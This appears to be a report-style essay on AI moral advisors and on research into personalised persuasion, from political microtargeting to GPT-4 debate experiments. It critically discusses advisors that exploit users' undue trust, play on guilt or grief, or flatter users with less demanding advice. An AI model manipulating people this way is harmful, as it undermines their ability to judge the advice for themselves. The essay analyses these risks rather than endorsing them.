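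Giubilini and Savulescu would let users choose a ready-made set of principles instead of supplying their own. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what this requires could use an advisor that Catholic experts had helped to program. The advisor might also know her partner's values and use sensors to detect states likely to distort her judgment, such as low blood sugar, which is associated with more aggression between spouses. It would rank her options by how well they fit her principles, and could suggest that she put off a difficult conversation. Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and has no personal interests or passions, but their advisor takes its principles from the user. They also want it to recommend suitable emotions, provide "psychologically engaging cues"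 to encourage them, and perhaps even act as a "persuader". These cues could easily involve psychological tailoring, but Giubilini and Savulescu say little about how the advisor should choose them.

Klincewicz doubts that working from a person's values will improve anyone whose values are the problem. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John might give justice and benevolence full weight and still ignore advice to report the officer, because he thinks Chinese people don't count morally. The AI advisor Klincewicz proposes would know what John had seen and perhaps which moral philosophy was closest to his own views. It would then give him an argument from Kant, utilitarianism, Rawls's theory of justice, or all three. John might well still prefer his racism, but he would have to face the conflict between it and a theory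 he found plausible.

So far this is content tailoring, but Klincewicz also notes that people sometimes trust machines more than they should, and he thinks a well-designed advisor could exploit that trust to persuade people like John. Undue trust gives John no reason to report the officer, and it would work just as well for an advisor designed to keep him quiet. Klincewicz answers the charge of paternalism by saying that persuasion leaves the decision to John, and that a machine can't look down on him because it has no attitudes. The second point helps answer Tsai's worry about disrespectful motives, but a machine without attitudes can still mislead someone.

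*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara 2021) proposes an advisor that asks questions instead of recommending answers. The proposal expands an assistant that Lara had designed with Jan Deckers. The advisor would have access to the user's provisional answer and her defense of it, and it would monitor her physical and mental state to warn her when she might be judging badly. It would ask whether her facts are right, whether she is using words precisely and whether her reasons support her conclusion. It would also tell her what the main ethical theories hold on the issue. Lara wants it to have no substantive moral values, so that it trains her to reason without leading her to a doctrine. He models it on the Socrates of Plato's *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas, rather than the Socrates of the early dialogues, who exposes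 people's ignorance and often annoys them. Landes and colleagues also favor Socratic designs.

Questions aren't automatically safer than arguments, though. "Could you forgive yourself if he fell tonight, after what happened to your mother?" plays on the daughter's guilt as effectively as any statement. Even a fair questioner has to choose which beliefs to examine. If the assistant questions only her reasons for keeping her father at home, it will lead her toward the care home without arguing for it.

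### The risk of entrenching present values

An advisor that works from a person's present values may only make her better at acting on bad ones. Lara expects few users to revise the values they have entered, especially if they think a reliable computer supports their decisions. He notes that Savulescu and Maslen accept that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. Liu, Moore and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that Giubilini and Savulescu treat users' values as static. O'Neill and colleagues add that a user might make less moral progress than she would by thinking for herself.

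Savulescu and Maslen's system has a particular problem here because it would adjust its weights to match the user's behavior. If a user gave promises a weight of 1 but kept breaking them, the system could lower that weight until its advice matched what she already did. This would work against the designers' aim of helping people live up to their values.

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that advice based on someone's own principles will often surprise her. A utilitarian might learn that she ought to give most of her income to charity. She could decide to give more, settle on a third of her income instead of half, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and abandon it. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". It is "wide" when a person also weighs her moral outlook against rival ones. The advisor could help by suggesting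 other values or describing what moral leaders had chosen in similar situations. Basic "moral filters" would stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal.

This reply assumes that the advisor will give unwelcome advice. Giubilini and Savulescu's would, because it applies the user's principles consistently whether or not she likes the result, but a chatbot might not. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the model gave everything to charity when it decided alone but suggested far less to the people it was advising. Richter (2026) raises a related concern about sycophantic advisors in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, arguing that critical judgment develops through resistance and that good friends and teachers don't approve of all our ideas. John would need more than unwelcome advice, since he can explain away advice that follows from his own stated values. He needs someone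 to challenge the belief that keeps him from applying those values, so an advisor would have to tailor its argument to what he believes without simply accepting it.

### No neutral audience

Anyone who writes a single argument for everyone still has some reader in mind, so a generic argument may be no safer than a tailored one. Rawls describes public justification as "argument addressed to others" that starts from premises we accept and think others could reasonably accept. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca went further in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), arguing that philosophers often claim to address all reasonable people, but that each constructs this "universal audience" from his own idea of what reasonable people are like.

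In the generic care-home argument, a parent's wish deserves great weight, but danger can override it. That argument is written for someone who sees a conflict between an old man's freedom and his safety. It leaves out the question facing a woman who grew up believing that children owe their parents a place in their own homes, which is what she owes her father. The argument fits her badly, though it isn't false, and it probably fits people who resemble its author rather well. O'Neill and colleagues similarly argue that designers' values influence every software advisor in ways users can't fully trace, and that even the order in which an advisor presents options can affect how people reason about them.

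So a ban on all tailoring would give everyone advice that fits one imagined reader, which isn't neutral. But that doesn't mean an advisor may fit its arguments to anything it knows about a person. Someone writing a generic argument can't use the memory of a particular reader's dead mother, and anyone can criticize the argument in public. To fix an argument that fits badly, an advisor needs to know the woman's beliefs and situation, not her neuroticism score, which wouldn't show what the argument had left out.

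### When conviction becomes better evidence

The likelihood-ratio arithmetic used against tailoring can also support it when tailoring removes a misunderstanding. The generic argument failed to convince 40% of listeners when its conclusion was right. Suppose three-quarters of them had misunderstood something. An advisor that clears this up will convince 90% of listeners when it is right. If it still convinces only 30% when it is wrong, a convinced listener who started with 50% confidence in the conclusion should move to 75%, instead of 67%. The table also shows what happens if the explanation changes how many people accept wrong conclusions.

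| Argument | Convinced if right | Convinced if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if convinced | Confidence if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 36% |
| Misunderstanding removed | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Same, but more people accept wrong conclusions | 90% | 45% | 2 | 67% | 15% |
| Same, but fewer people accept wrong conclusions | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |

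The last column shows a further benefit. Someone who remains unconvinced by the generic argument may just have misunderstood it, so her doubt is weak evidence that the conclusion is wrong. If she still has doubts after the advisor clears up the misunderstanding, they are much stronger evidence.

All this assumes that clearing up a misunderstanding won't also convince many more people of wrong conclusions. The daughter's case shows why that assumption may hold. Suppose she thinks that because her father can choose his own lunch, he must also be able to decide where to live. The advisor explains that doctors assess capacity separately for each decision. If her father doesn't understand the danger at home, this removes a bad reason for resisting the move, but if he does, it shows her that the advisor's case for overriding him is weak. She can use the explanation to test the advisor's argument,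 which she couldn't do with a reminder of how her mother died.

But a clear explanation may also win over people who reject a wrong conclusion only because they have misunderstood the argument for it. If this raised the share convinced of wrong conclusions to 45%, being convinced would be no better evidence that a conclusion was right than it was with the generic argument. Above 45% it would be worse evidence, even if everything the advisor said was true. This case for tailoring therefore supports explanations that help people judge, and a higher rate of agreement doesn't show that an explanation has helped them do that.

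### How much of the case supports psychological tailoring

Most of this case supports only content tailoring. Socrates needed to know Cephalus's answers but not his temperament. An advisor can correct the daughter's mistake about capacity without knowing whether she is agreeable or anxious. The likelihood-ratio argument doesn't support Klincewicz's plan to exploit undue trust either, because such trust makes people more willing to accept an advisor's conclusions whether or not those conclusions are right.

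The warnings are a harder case. Savulescu and Maslen, Giubilini and Savulescu, and Lara would all let an advisor track tiredness or strong emotion, which are vulnerabilities in the sense used here, so that it can tell the user to be careful. "You've hardly slept, so leave this until tomorrow" isn't an argument for or against the care home, so a rule against fitting arguments to vulnerabilities could allow such warnings, while a rule against using the information at all would forbid them.

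Sometimes a person's state or identity keeps her from considering a reason. If the daughter is grieving and exhausted, she may take in three gentle sentences about her father's dementia but not a page on the law of capacity. A man who stops listening to anything that sounds like the other political party might consider the same point in his own party's vocabulary. In both cases, wording that suits the person can work like clearing up a misunderstanding, and this is probably the best argument for allowing some psychological tailoring. But while the gentle sentences contain only facts about her father, which the daughter can still examine and reject, the party vocabulary can also suggest that people on the man's side believe the point. That would make a bad argument more attractive too.

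The clearest support for fitting an argument to someone's character simply because it will persuade her is ancient. Plato's *Phaedrus* says the true orator must learn which speeches suit which kinds of soul, but only after he has learned the truth about his subject. On moral questions, there is no agreed way to check that an advisor has done so. Aristotle was writing largely for speakers in courts and assemblies, where an opponent would reply, but the daughter hears only the advisor.

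## The case that tailoring adds little: research on psychological microtargeting

Sceptics doubt that it matters much which argument the daughter hears, though supporters of a ban and defenders of tailoring both assume it does. The sceptics accept that a good argument can move people, but think it usually moves most people about equally, so knowing the listener helps a persuader little. Their doubts came from research on advertising and election campaigns, in which people wrote the messages and computers at most decided who would see them.

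### What has to be true for tailoring to help

Tailoring can help only if people differ in which argument moves them most. It isn't enough that some people are easier to persuade than others. The gain from tailoring is what a persuader achieves by giving each person the argument that works best on that person, minus what the best single argument achieves when everyone hears it:

gain = (average over people of their best argument's effect) − (average effect of the single best argument for all)

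Suppose half of an advisor's users are orderly and half are sociable. The table shows invented effects of two arguments for the care home, in points on a 100-point scale.

| What users hear | Orderly users | Sociable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears about planning ahead | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone hears about the family's relief | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Each group hears its better argument | 6 | 6 | 6 |
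| The same, but the advisor misjudges 30% of users | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Perfect tailoring has an effect of 6 points, 1 more than the best generic argument, while a mismatched argument has an effect of 4. If the advisor misjudges 30% of its users, the average effect is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, and the gain shrinks to 0.4. If it misjudges half of them, the gain disappears.

Tailoring also adds nothing if the same argument works best for both groups. Suppose the planning argument moves orderly users by 8 points and sociable users by 3, while the other argument moves them by 6 and 2. The orderly users are much easier to persuade, but the advisor should still give everyone the planning argument.

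Many experiments compare people who got the matching message with people who got the mismatched one. In the table, that difference is 6 − 4 = 2 points, twice the real gain from tailoring. With two equal groups and two messages, the gain can never be more than half the difference, because sending everyone the better message does at least as well as the average of the matched and mismatched results.

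An advertiser usually has room for one message, but an advisor can give several reasons. If an AI advisor gave everyone both of the arguments it would otherwise choose between, it might get most of the benefit of tailoring without knowing anything about them, provided the weaker argument didn't put people off.

### Do different people respond to different arguments?

In his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, receive the same persuasive information, their opinions tend to move in the same direction and by similar amounts, though they start and finish far apart. With Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, he also tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people. The average advertisement shifted opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point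 scale, and the effect varied little with the viewer's party. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) describes "small and uniform effects" as the consistent finding of political science.

If each argument moves every group by the same amount, the same argument is best for all of them and tailoring by group gains nothing. But group averages can hide differences between individuals. Democrats and Republicans might both move by 5 points on average because each party contains some people who move by 6 and others who move by 4. A persuader who knew only people's party couldn't use that difference, but one who had read their private messages might. Voters also have settled opinions about presidential candidates, whereas the daughter may never have thought about when a parent's refusal stops being binding.

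Some messages work better than others. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so failures could not have been left out. The average advertisement changed people's immediate voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Effects varied only slightly around these averages, but enough to matter politically.

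A campaign can therefore gain by testing its messages and sending everyone the best one. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, thinks campaigners probably waste much of this opportunity because they can't set aside their own reactions to an advertisement when guessing how it will affect people unlike them. On this view, ordinary testing deserves more attention than personalization. A developer could test moral arguments in the same way, even under a ban on tailoring.

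### Matching advertisements to personality

Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen ran an early test of tailoring in *Personalized Persuasion* (2012). They wrote five advertisements for the same cell phone, each aimed at one of the Big Five traits, and surveyed 324 people. Hirsh explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles* that they wanted to try characteristics that cut across demographic groups. People rated an advertisement more positively the better it fitted their personality. But people may like an advertisement without buying the phone, and a correlation between fit and liking doesn't show that tailoring would have worked better than showing everyone the best of the five. One advertisement could have been nearly everyone's favorite, even if the people it fitted liked it more than others did.

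*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test, which measured behavior. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns, two of them only on Facebook, that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their "Likes", the pages and topics they had said they liked. For example, in an existing database of personality tests, people who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

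The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and the campaign showed each kind to both groups. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one, but they were no more likely to click. The campaign produced 390 purchases in total.

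| Purchases per million women reached | Advertisements for introverts | Advertisements for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted audience | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverted audience | 114 | 144 |

Matched advertisements produced about 151 purchases per million and mismatched ones about 98, a ratio of 1.54. But the retailer could have shown everyone the advertisements for introverts, which averaged 136. Tailoring gained 15 purchases per million over that, or about 11%. Even this gain is uncertain, because it depends on extraverts preferring their own advertisements. They made 144 purchases per million with those and 114 with the advertisements for introverts, a difference small enough to be chance.

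In the second campaign, for a crossword app, tailoring gained nothing over showing everyone the best single advertisement. The advertisement designed for people low in openness did better with both audiences. Among people low in openness, it led 0.96% to install the app, compared with 0.41% for the other advertisement. Among people high in openness, it did slightly better, with 0.54% against 0.48%. Matz and colleagues report that matching made people 1.31 times as likely to install the app, and note that the effect came mainly from people low in openness.

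The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to people who already liked similar games and who turned out to be rather introverted. The company's usual text promised "intense action". The tailored text began, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" and raised installations from 0.32% to 0.37%. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so it can't show whether the new text suited introverts or was just better. However, Matz and colleagues say a supplementary analysis suggests that general appeal wasn't the whole explanation.

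They also regard their results as a conservative estimate, since they judged each person by a single Like. The formula supports this, because a persuader who misjudges fewer people gains more.

### The dispute over Facebook's algorithm

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that nobody had assigned the advertisements at random. Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the users it predicts will respond, so two advertisements bought for the same audience can reach different people within it. If the extravert advertisements reached people more inclined to buy in the extraverted audience than in the introverted one, those advertisements would look well matched even if personality made no difference.

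*New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) describes the same problem in the comparison tools that advertising platforms offer, which academic researchers may be tempted to use for experiments. The platform shows different advertisements to different users based on the advertisements' content, so a researcher can't separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of who was chosen to see it.

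In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but thought them unlikely to explain these results. They have a point, because an algorithm that found better customers for one advertisement would make that advertisement look better with both audiences. To imitate a matching effect, the algorithm would have to favor different advertisements in different audiences. It could, because its predictions depend on both the user and the advertisement. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where one advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the other only 8,926.

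Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, claimed that the findings refuted psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al*. Taken at face value, the purchase and installation figures support a view between these two. Tailoring showed a small and uncertain gain in one campaign and no gain in another.

Some later research has studied political advertisements rather than shopping ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* drew on 1,552 political advertisements that British users saw on Facebook between December 2019 and December 2021. The researchers used a language model to estimate how strongly each advertisement would appeal to people high in openness, then showed participants targeted advertisements with or without a warning. The warning didn't remove the targeted advertisements' persuasive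 advantage. Disclosure may therefore reveal tailoring without helping people resist it.

Microtargeting can also work without fitting the argument to anyone. *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2016 campaigners used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find nonwhite users and discourage them from voting. The harm came from choosing whom to address, which a moral advisor doesn't do because its users come to it.

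### When one fact is enough

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring the gain in the formula. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes their method. They first showed video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, and trained a machine learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then gave each of more than 5,000 new participants either the model's choice, the advertisement that had done best overall, a random advertisement, or only basic information.

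The new participants were essential because the first round alone would probably have made tailoring look better than it was. Any advertisement can do well in a test by luck, and picking a separate winner for each of many small groups leaves more room for luck than picking one winner for everybody.

The targeted advertisements were about 70% more effective than the best single one. If the best single advertisement had moved people by 3 points, the targeted ones would have moved them by about 5. But this advantage came from targeting by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, and using up to four, including age and moral values, didn't increase it. The advantage also appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and it was smaller in a second experiment, in which the model chose which issue to raise with each person.

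These results count against a simple version of the sceptics' case, since people did differ in what persuaded them. They also suggest that a detailed psychological profile may be little more useful than one well-chosen fact. This offers limited reassurance about moral advice, because a rule that kept personality scores from the advisor would still let it use the daughter's parish, which she mentioned in passing.

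### What 702 experiments show

A large meta-analysis is harder for sceptics to explain. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 702 experiments with a total of 206,482 participants. The experiments tested "motivational matching", which means fitting a message to the listener's goals, needs, values or similar concerns. This includes moral reframing and much of what counts as psychological tailoring in this report.

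Receiving a matched message correlated with being persuaded at an average of *r* = .20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.40. Earlier meta-analyses of messages fitted mainly to demographic facts or beliefs about health had usually found correlations below .10. The correlation was .30 when matched messages were compared with messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only .17 when they were compared with generic messages.

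Even .17 is a large effect, corresponding to a *d* of about 0.35, or nearly 9 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive chatbots achieved about that much in total, compared with no persuasion. If an advisor could add that much just by knowing its user's motives, the sceptics would be wrong.

There are good reasons to expect less. In 64% of the experiments, the participants were students. Almost all the measurements of attitudes and intentions took place on the same day as the message, and the benefit shrank considerably over time. Matching also worked better for consumer products than for health, and people's opinions about an unfamiliar phone are probably easier to change than their beliefs about what they owe their fathers. The generic messages weren't necessarily the best possible, so the comparison may overstate the gain from matching.

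The results also varied widely. For most outcomes, a future result would probably fall somewhere between −.20 or lower and above .50. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues therefore have only moderate confidence that a new attempt at matching would help at all, although they are very confident that the average effect is positive.

Two of their other findings matter for conversations. First, matching worked better when researchers had induced the motive (.22), for instance with a task that made people cautious, than when they had measured it (.17). This may be because a message fits best when it suits what the person feels at the time, which may differ from her usual character. If so, appealing to the daughter's fear after last night's fall might persuade her more than matching the argument to her neuroticism score. Second, in experiments that compared the two directly, matching more characteristics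 beat matching fewer by .16. Tappin and colleagues found no benefit from adding characteristics, perhaps because they chose from a fixed set of finished advertisements, where knowing four things about someone helps little if no advertisement suits that combination.

### Moral reframing and the cost of a wrong guess

Some of the best-known work on moral reframing is a set of six studies that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2015. They found that people arguing about politics tend to appeal to their own moral values, but that arguments usually work better on opponents when they appeal to the opponents' values. For example, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading an argument that gay couples are patriotic Americans than after reading one about fairness. The studies also covered other issues, including health care and military spending.

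In 2023, Willer, Jan Voelkel and Joseph Mernyk published two experiments with more than 4,000 Americans. Conservatives and, unexpectedly, moderates gave more support to a candidate with left-wing economic policies when he defended them in terms of family, patriotism and tradition than when he spoke of equality and social justice. This supports reframing, but it also suggests that part of the benefit might come from a generally better message, which the candidate could use with everyone unless it lost him too many liberal votes.

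Both examples compare an appeal to conservative values with an appeal to liberal ones. If a conservative prefers the first, the comparison can't show whether the first attracted them or the second put them off. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated these effects by adding a neutral message. They showed each of 1,101 American adults one of three advertisements for an invented charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighborhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised meetings with community leaders.

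Among moderate liberals, the liberal appeal raised opinions of the charity by only 0.07 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, while the conservative appeal lowered them by 1.05. Only people at the political extremes responded significantly better to a matching appeal than to the others. For most people in between, the neutral appeal was best or about as good as the matching one. A mismatched appeal also made people more inclined to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

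On these figures, a correct guess with moderate liberals gains 0.07 and a wrong one loses 1.05, so a persuader who mistakes more than about one in sixteen of them for conservatives would do better to send everyone the neutral message. The advertisements stated their political slant openly, and a subtler appeal would probably lose less when it missed. But some tailored appeals, such as "Catholics like you know", are also overt, and a chatbot that guesses a user's values from a few remarks could easily be wrong more than one time in sixteen.

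An earlier experiment by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, with 689 people, shows that a mistake in tailoring can backfire even when it doesn't involve politics or what matters most to a person. They described a volunteering opportunity in ways that conflicted with one of people's reasons for volunteering, such as helping their career or learning something. Intentions to volunteer fell by 0.5 standard deviations when that reason was less important to the person and by 0.78 standard deviations when it was important.

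### How a correct match can backfire

Tailoring can also backfire even when the persuader has judged the person correctly. Richard Petty and Duane Wegener found in 1998 that people examine an argument more closely when it appeals to something they care about. They compared people who care a lot about the image they present with people who care more about a product's quality. Matching the argument to what the person cared about made strong arguments more persuasive, but it made weak arguments less persuasive because people noticed the flaws in them.

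This would be a welcome result for moral advice. The generic argument in the earlier example convinced 60% of listeners when its conclusion was right and 30% when it was wrong. If a matched version made people think harder, and so convinced 70% and 20%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 3.5, and a listener who started at even odds could be 78% confident after being convinced. The daughter might look more carefully at an argument about loyalty because loyalty matters to her, and see that it doesn't follow that her father has to move. But not every match will have this effect. Someone exhausted or frightened may be unable to examine any argument closely, and an appeal to guilt may hold a listener's attention without helping her judge the argument.

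People can also react against the tailoring itself. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), marketing researcher Jacob Teeny warns that too much personalization could backfire if people find it invasive or creepy. An advertiser would lose a sale this way, but a daughter startled by a mention of her mother's death might stop trusting good advice as well.

### "When", not "whether"

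*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for targeted messages written by GPT-4 over its best untargeted ones. In a 2024 letter responding to the paper, Teeny and Sandra Matz, who led the Facebook studies, argued that researchers should ask when personalized persuasion works rather than whether it does. Chloe Wittenberg, who worked with Tappin, says much the same about political advertising.

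In later work that Kellogg Insight describes, Teeny and Matz sort the possible conditions into four kinds: how a persuader gathers information about people, what the information is about, how the persuader turns it into a message, and how the message reaches them. Studies that look alike can differ on all four, so a null result from one combination is weak evidence about another. For example, Matz guessed personality from one Like and chose between finished advertisements, while Tappin used facts that participants had supplied about themselves and used a model to choose the video.

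This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one failed experiment settles the matter, and the wide variation in the meta-analysis supports it. But it also makes the claim for tailoring hard to refute, because defenders can blame any failure on the conditions. Their claim is useful only if they say in advance which conditions will produce a gain. Two of these conditions follow from the formula. People must rank the available arguments differently, and the persuader must be able to tell how each person ranks them.

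Almost none of this research tested the kind of tailoring that defenders of moral advisors care about most. The advertisers didn't know what their audiences believed about the facts or which objections they had, and they couldn't use an advertisement to ask, or to correct a wrong guess when someone objected. An answer to the daughter's objection about her promise is no use to someone who never made a promise. People clearly differ in ways like this, so the formula leaves room for a gain even if fitting arguments to personality adds nothing.

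## Do language models persuade better when they know who they are talking to?

Language models removed two limits of the older research. An advertiser had to choose among a few finished messages, while a model can write a new one for each person in seconds and respond to their replies. If tailoring had disappointed only because it took too much work to do well, chatbots should be much more persuasive when they know about their users.

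Most experiments have found a small gain in persuasiveness or none, though a few have found a sizable one. Some of the difference in results comes from what the researchers told the model about each person. Much of the rest comes from how they measured success, since some asked people which message they preferred and others checked whether people's opinions had changed.

### Messages that people liked better

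Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. They gave the models short instructions, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first two experiments, participants saw the resulting advertisement next to one for reserved and quiet people, and rated on a single scale which was more effective. The more extraverted they were, the more they favored the version for extraverts. Advertisements for people high or low in openness showed the same pattern, but those for agreeableness never did.

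In another experiment, closer to moral advice, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favor of climate action, one for each moral foundation, and 192 participants divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one. The loyalty speech was about protecting one's community and country, and the fairness speech was about poor communities that suffer most from climate change. People who scored higher on loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech. There was no detectable effect of this kind for care or purity.

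This doesn't show that anyone became more willing to support climate action. Participants had to hand out all 100 points, so even someone unmoved by every speech might have picked a favorite. Matz and colleagues chose this measure to separate people's liking for a speech from their views on the topic. In a later experiment, each participant saw only one speech and one phone advertisement. People rated the matching ones as more effective, but Matz and colleagues detected no increase in how much they were willing to pay for the phone or give to the politician.

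Only the last of the seven experiments compared tailored messages with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements aimed at each person's most pronounced trait. When people judged the first advertisement they saw for a weekend in Rome, those with a tailored one said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those with a generic one. Tailoring had no detectable benefit for sneakers.

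Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, applied the idea to politics. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political advertisements for people high or low in openness, and about 800 British participants per model rated ten of the rewritten versions. Participants rated an advertisement slightly lower the further its style was from their own personality. This effect was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the original advertisements, and for GPT-3's versions it narrowly missed statistical significance.

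Simchon and colleagues estimated that if 100,000 people saw advertisements that fitted their personality perfectly instead of typically mismatched ones, 2,490 more of them would be persuaded. They counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. To support this measure, they cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. The ratings are therefore informative, but they account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many people would change their minds.

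### A first test of changed opinions

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts measured support for the policy itself. Each of their 8,587 American participants reported seven demographic and three political facts about themselves. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a roughly 200-word message on one of four issues, such as support for NATO, using one to nine of these facts. Other participants got a message GPT-4 had written without these facts, or one written for someone with different characteristics. A control group read nothing.

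The generic messages moved opinions by 6.20 points on average, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that tailoring helps. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages did clearly worse, moving opinions by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the generic ones. The number of facts GPT-4 had about the person also made no detectable difference.

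The researchers suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have only a rough average of a group's opinions and therefore write for a stereotype. If a model has the information that the woman in the care-home example is Catholic, it may write for a typical Catholic. She may not resemble one, so the argument may persuade her less than one written without that information.

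In the letter that asked "when" tailoring works, Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages, and that "simple sociodemographics" were the wrong material compared with rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point. In their own data, people who received a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to say it would best persuade someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts found the second point puzzling, because party, race, age and gender shape political opinions and campaigns can obtain such facts. They added that several of the studies Teeny and Matz relied on had not measured attitude change.

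The reply is convincing for election campaigns but less reassuring about a chatbot that a woman has confided in for months, because the chatbot may well have the richer information about her that Teeny and Matz had in mind.

### What the 81% figure compares

People most often cite a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues as proof that tailoring works. Each of 900 participants debated GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, and participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the six demographic and political facts about the participant, which the researchers told GPT-4 to use "astutely".

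| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% increase reflects both the switch from a human to GPT-4 and the use of personal data, but later work often attributes all of it to the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites the figure as the advantage of a personalized persuader over one without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive.

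Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 measures the benefit of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, an increase in odds of about 49%, which Salvi and colleagues originally reported as just significant (P = 0.04). Their 2026 correction no longer rules out zero benefit, so the best-known evidence for tailoring by a chatbot is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

On the topics that people felt most strongly about, even the comparison with humans who had no data was inconclusive, with an increase of 64.2% and a P value of 0.14. That comparison used only a third of the debates, so it doesn't show that strong opinions make people harder to persuade. An analysis of the wording also didn't show how GPT-4 used the data, since its texts had very similar linguistic features whether or not it had them. It may have chosen different arguments, which counts of word types would miss.

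The debate format also limits how far the result applies to advice. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they had defended. Someone who asks an advisor what she ought to do has no assigned side to defend, so tailoring may have less resistance to overcome.

Comparisons between models and people can't fill this gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Only one of its twelve estimates involved personalization, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

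### Larger experiments with smaller gains

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether tailoring makes GPT-4 more persuasive in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 usually argued against the participant's existing view. Some participants read one generic message, some read one message tailored to facts about them, including their religion, income, occupation and party, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model.

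Nearly every version moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message had no detectable advantage over the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

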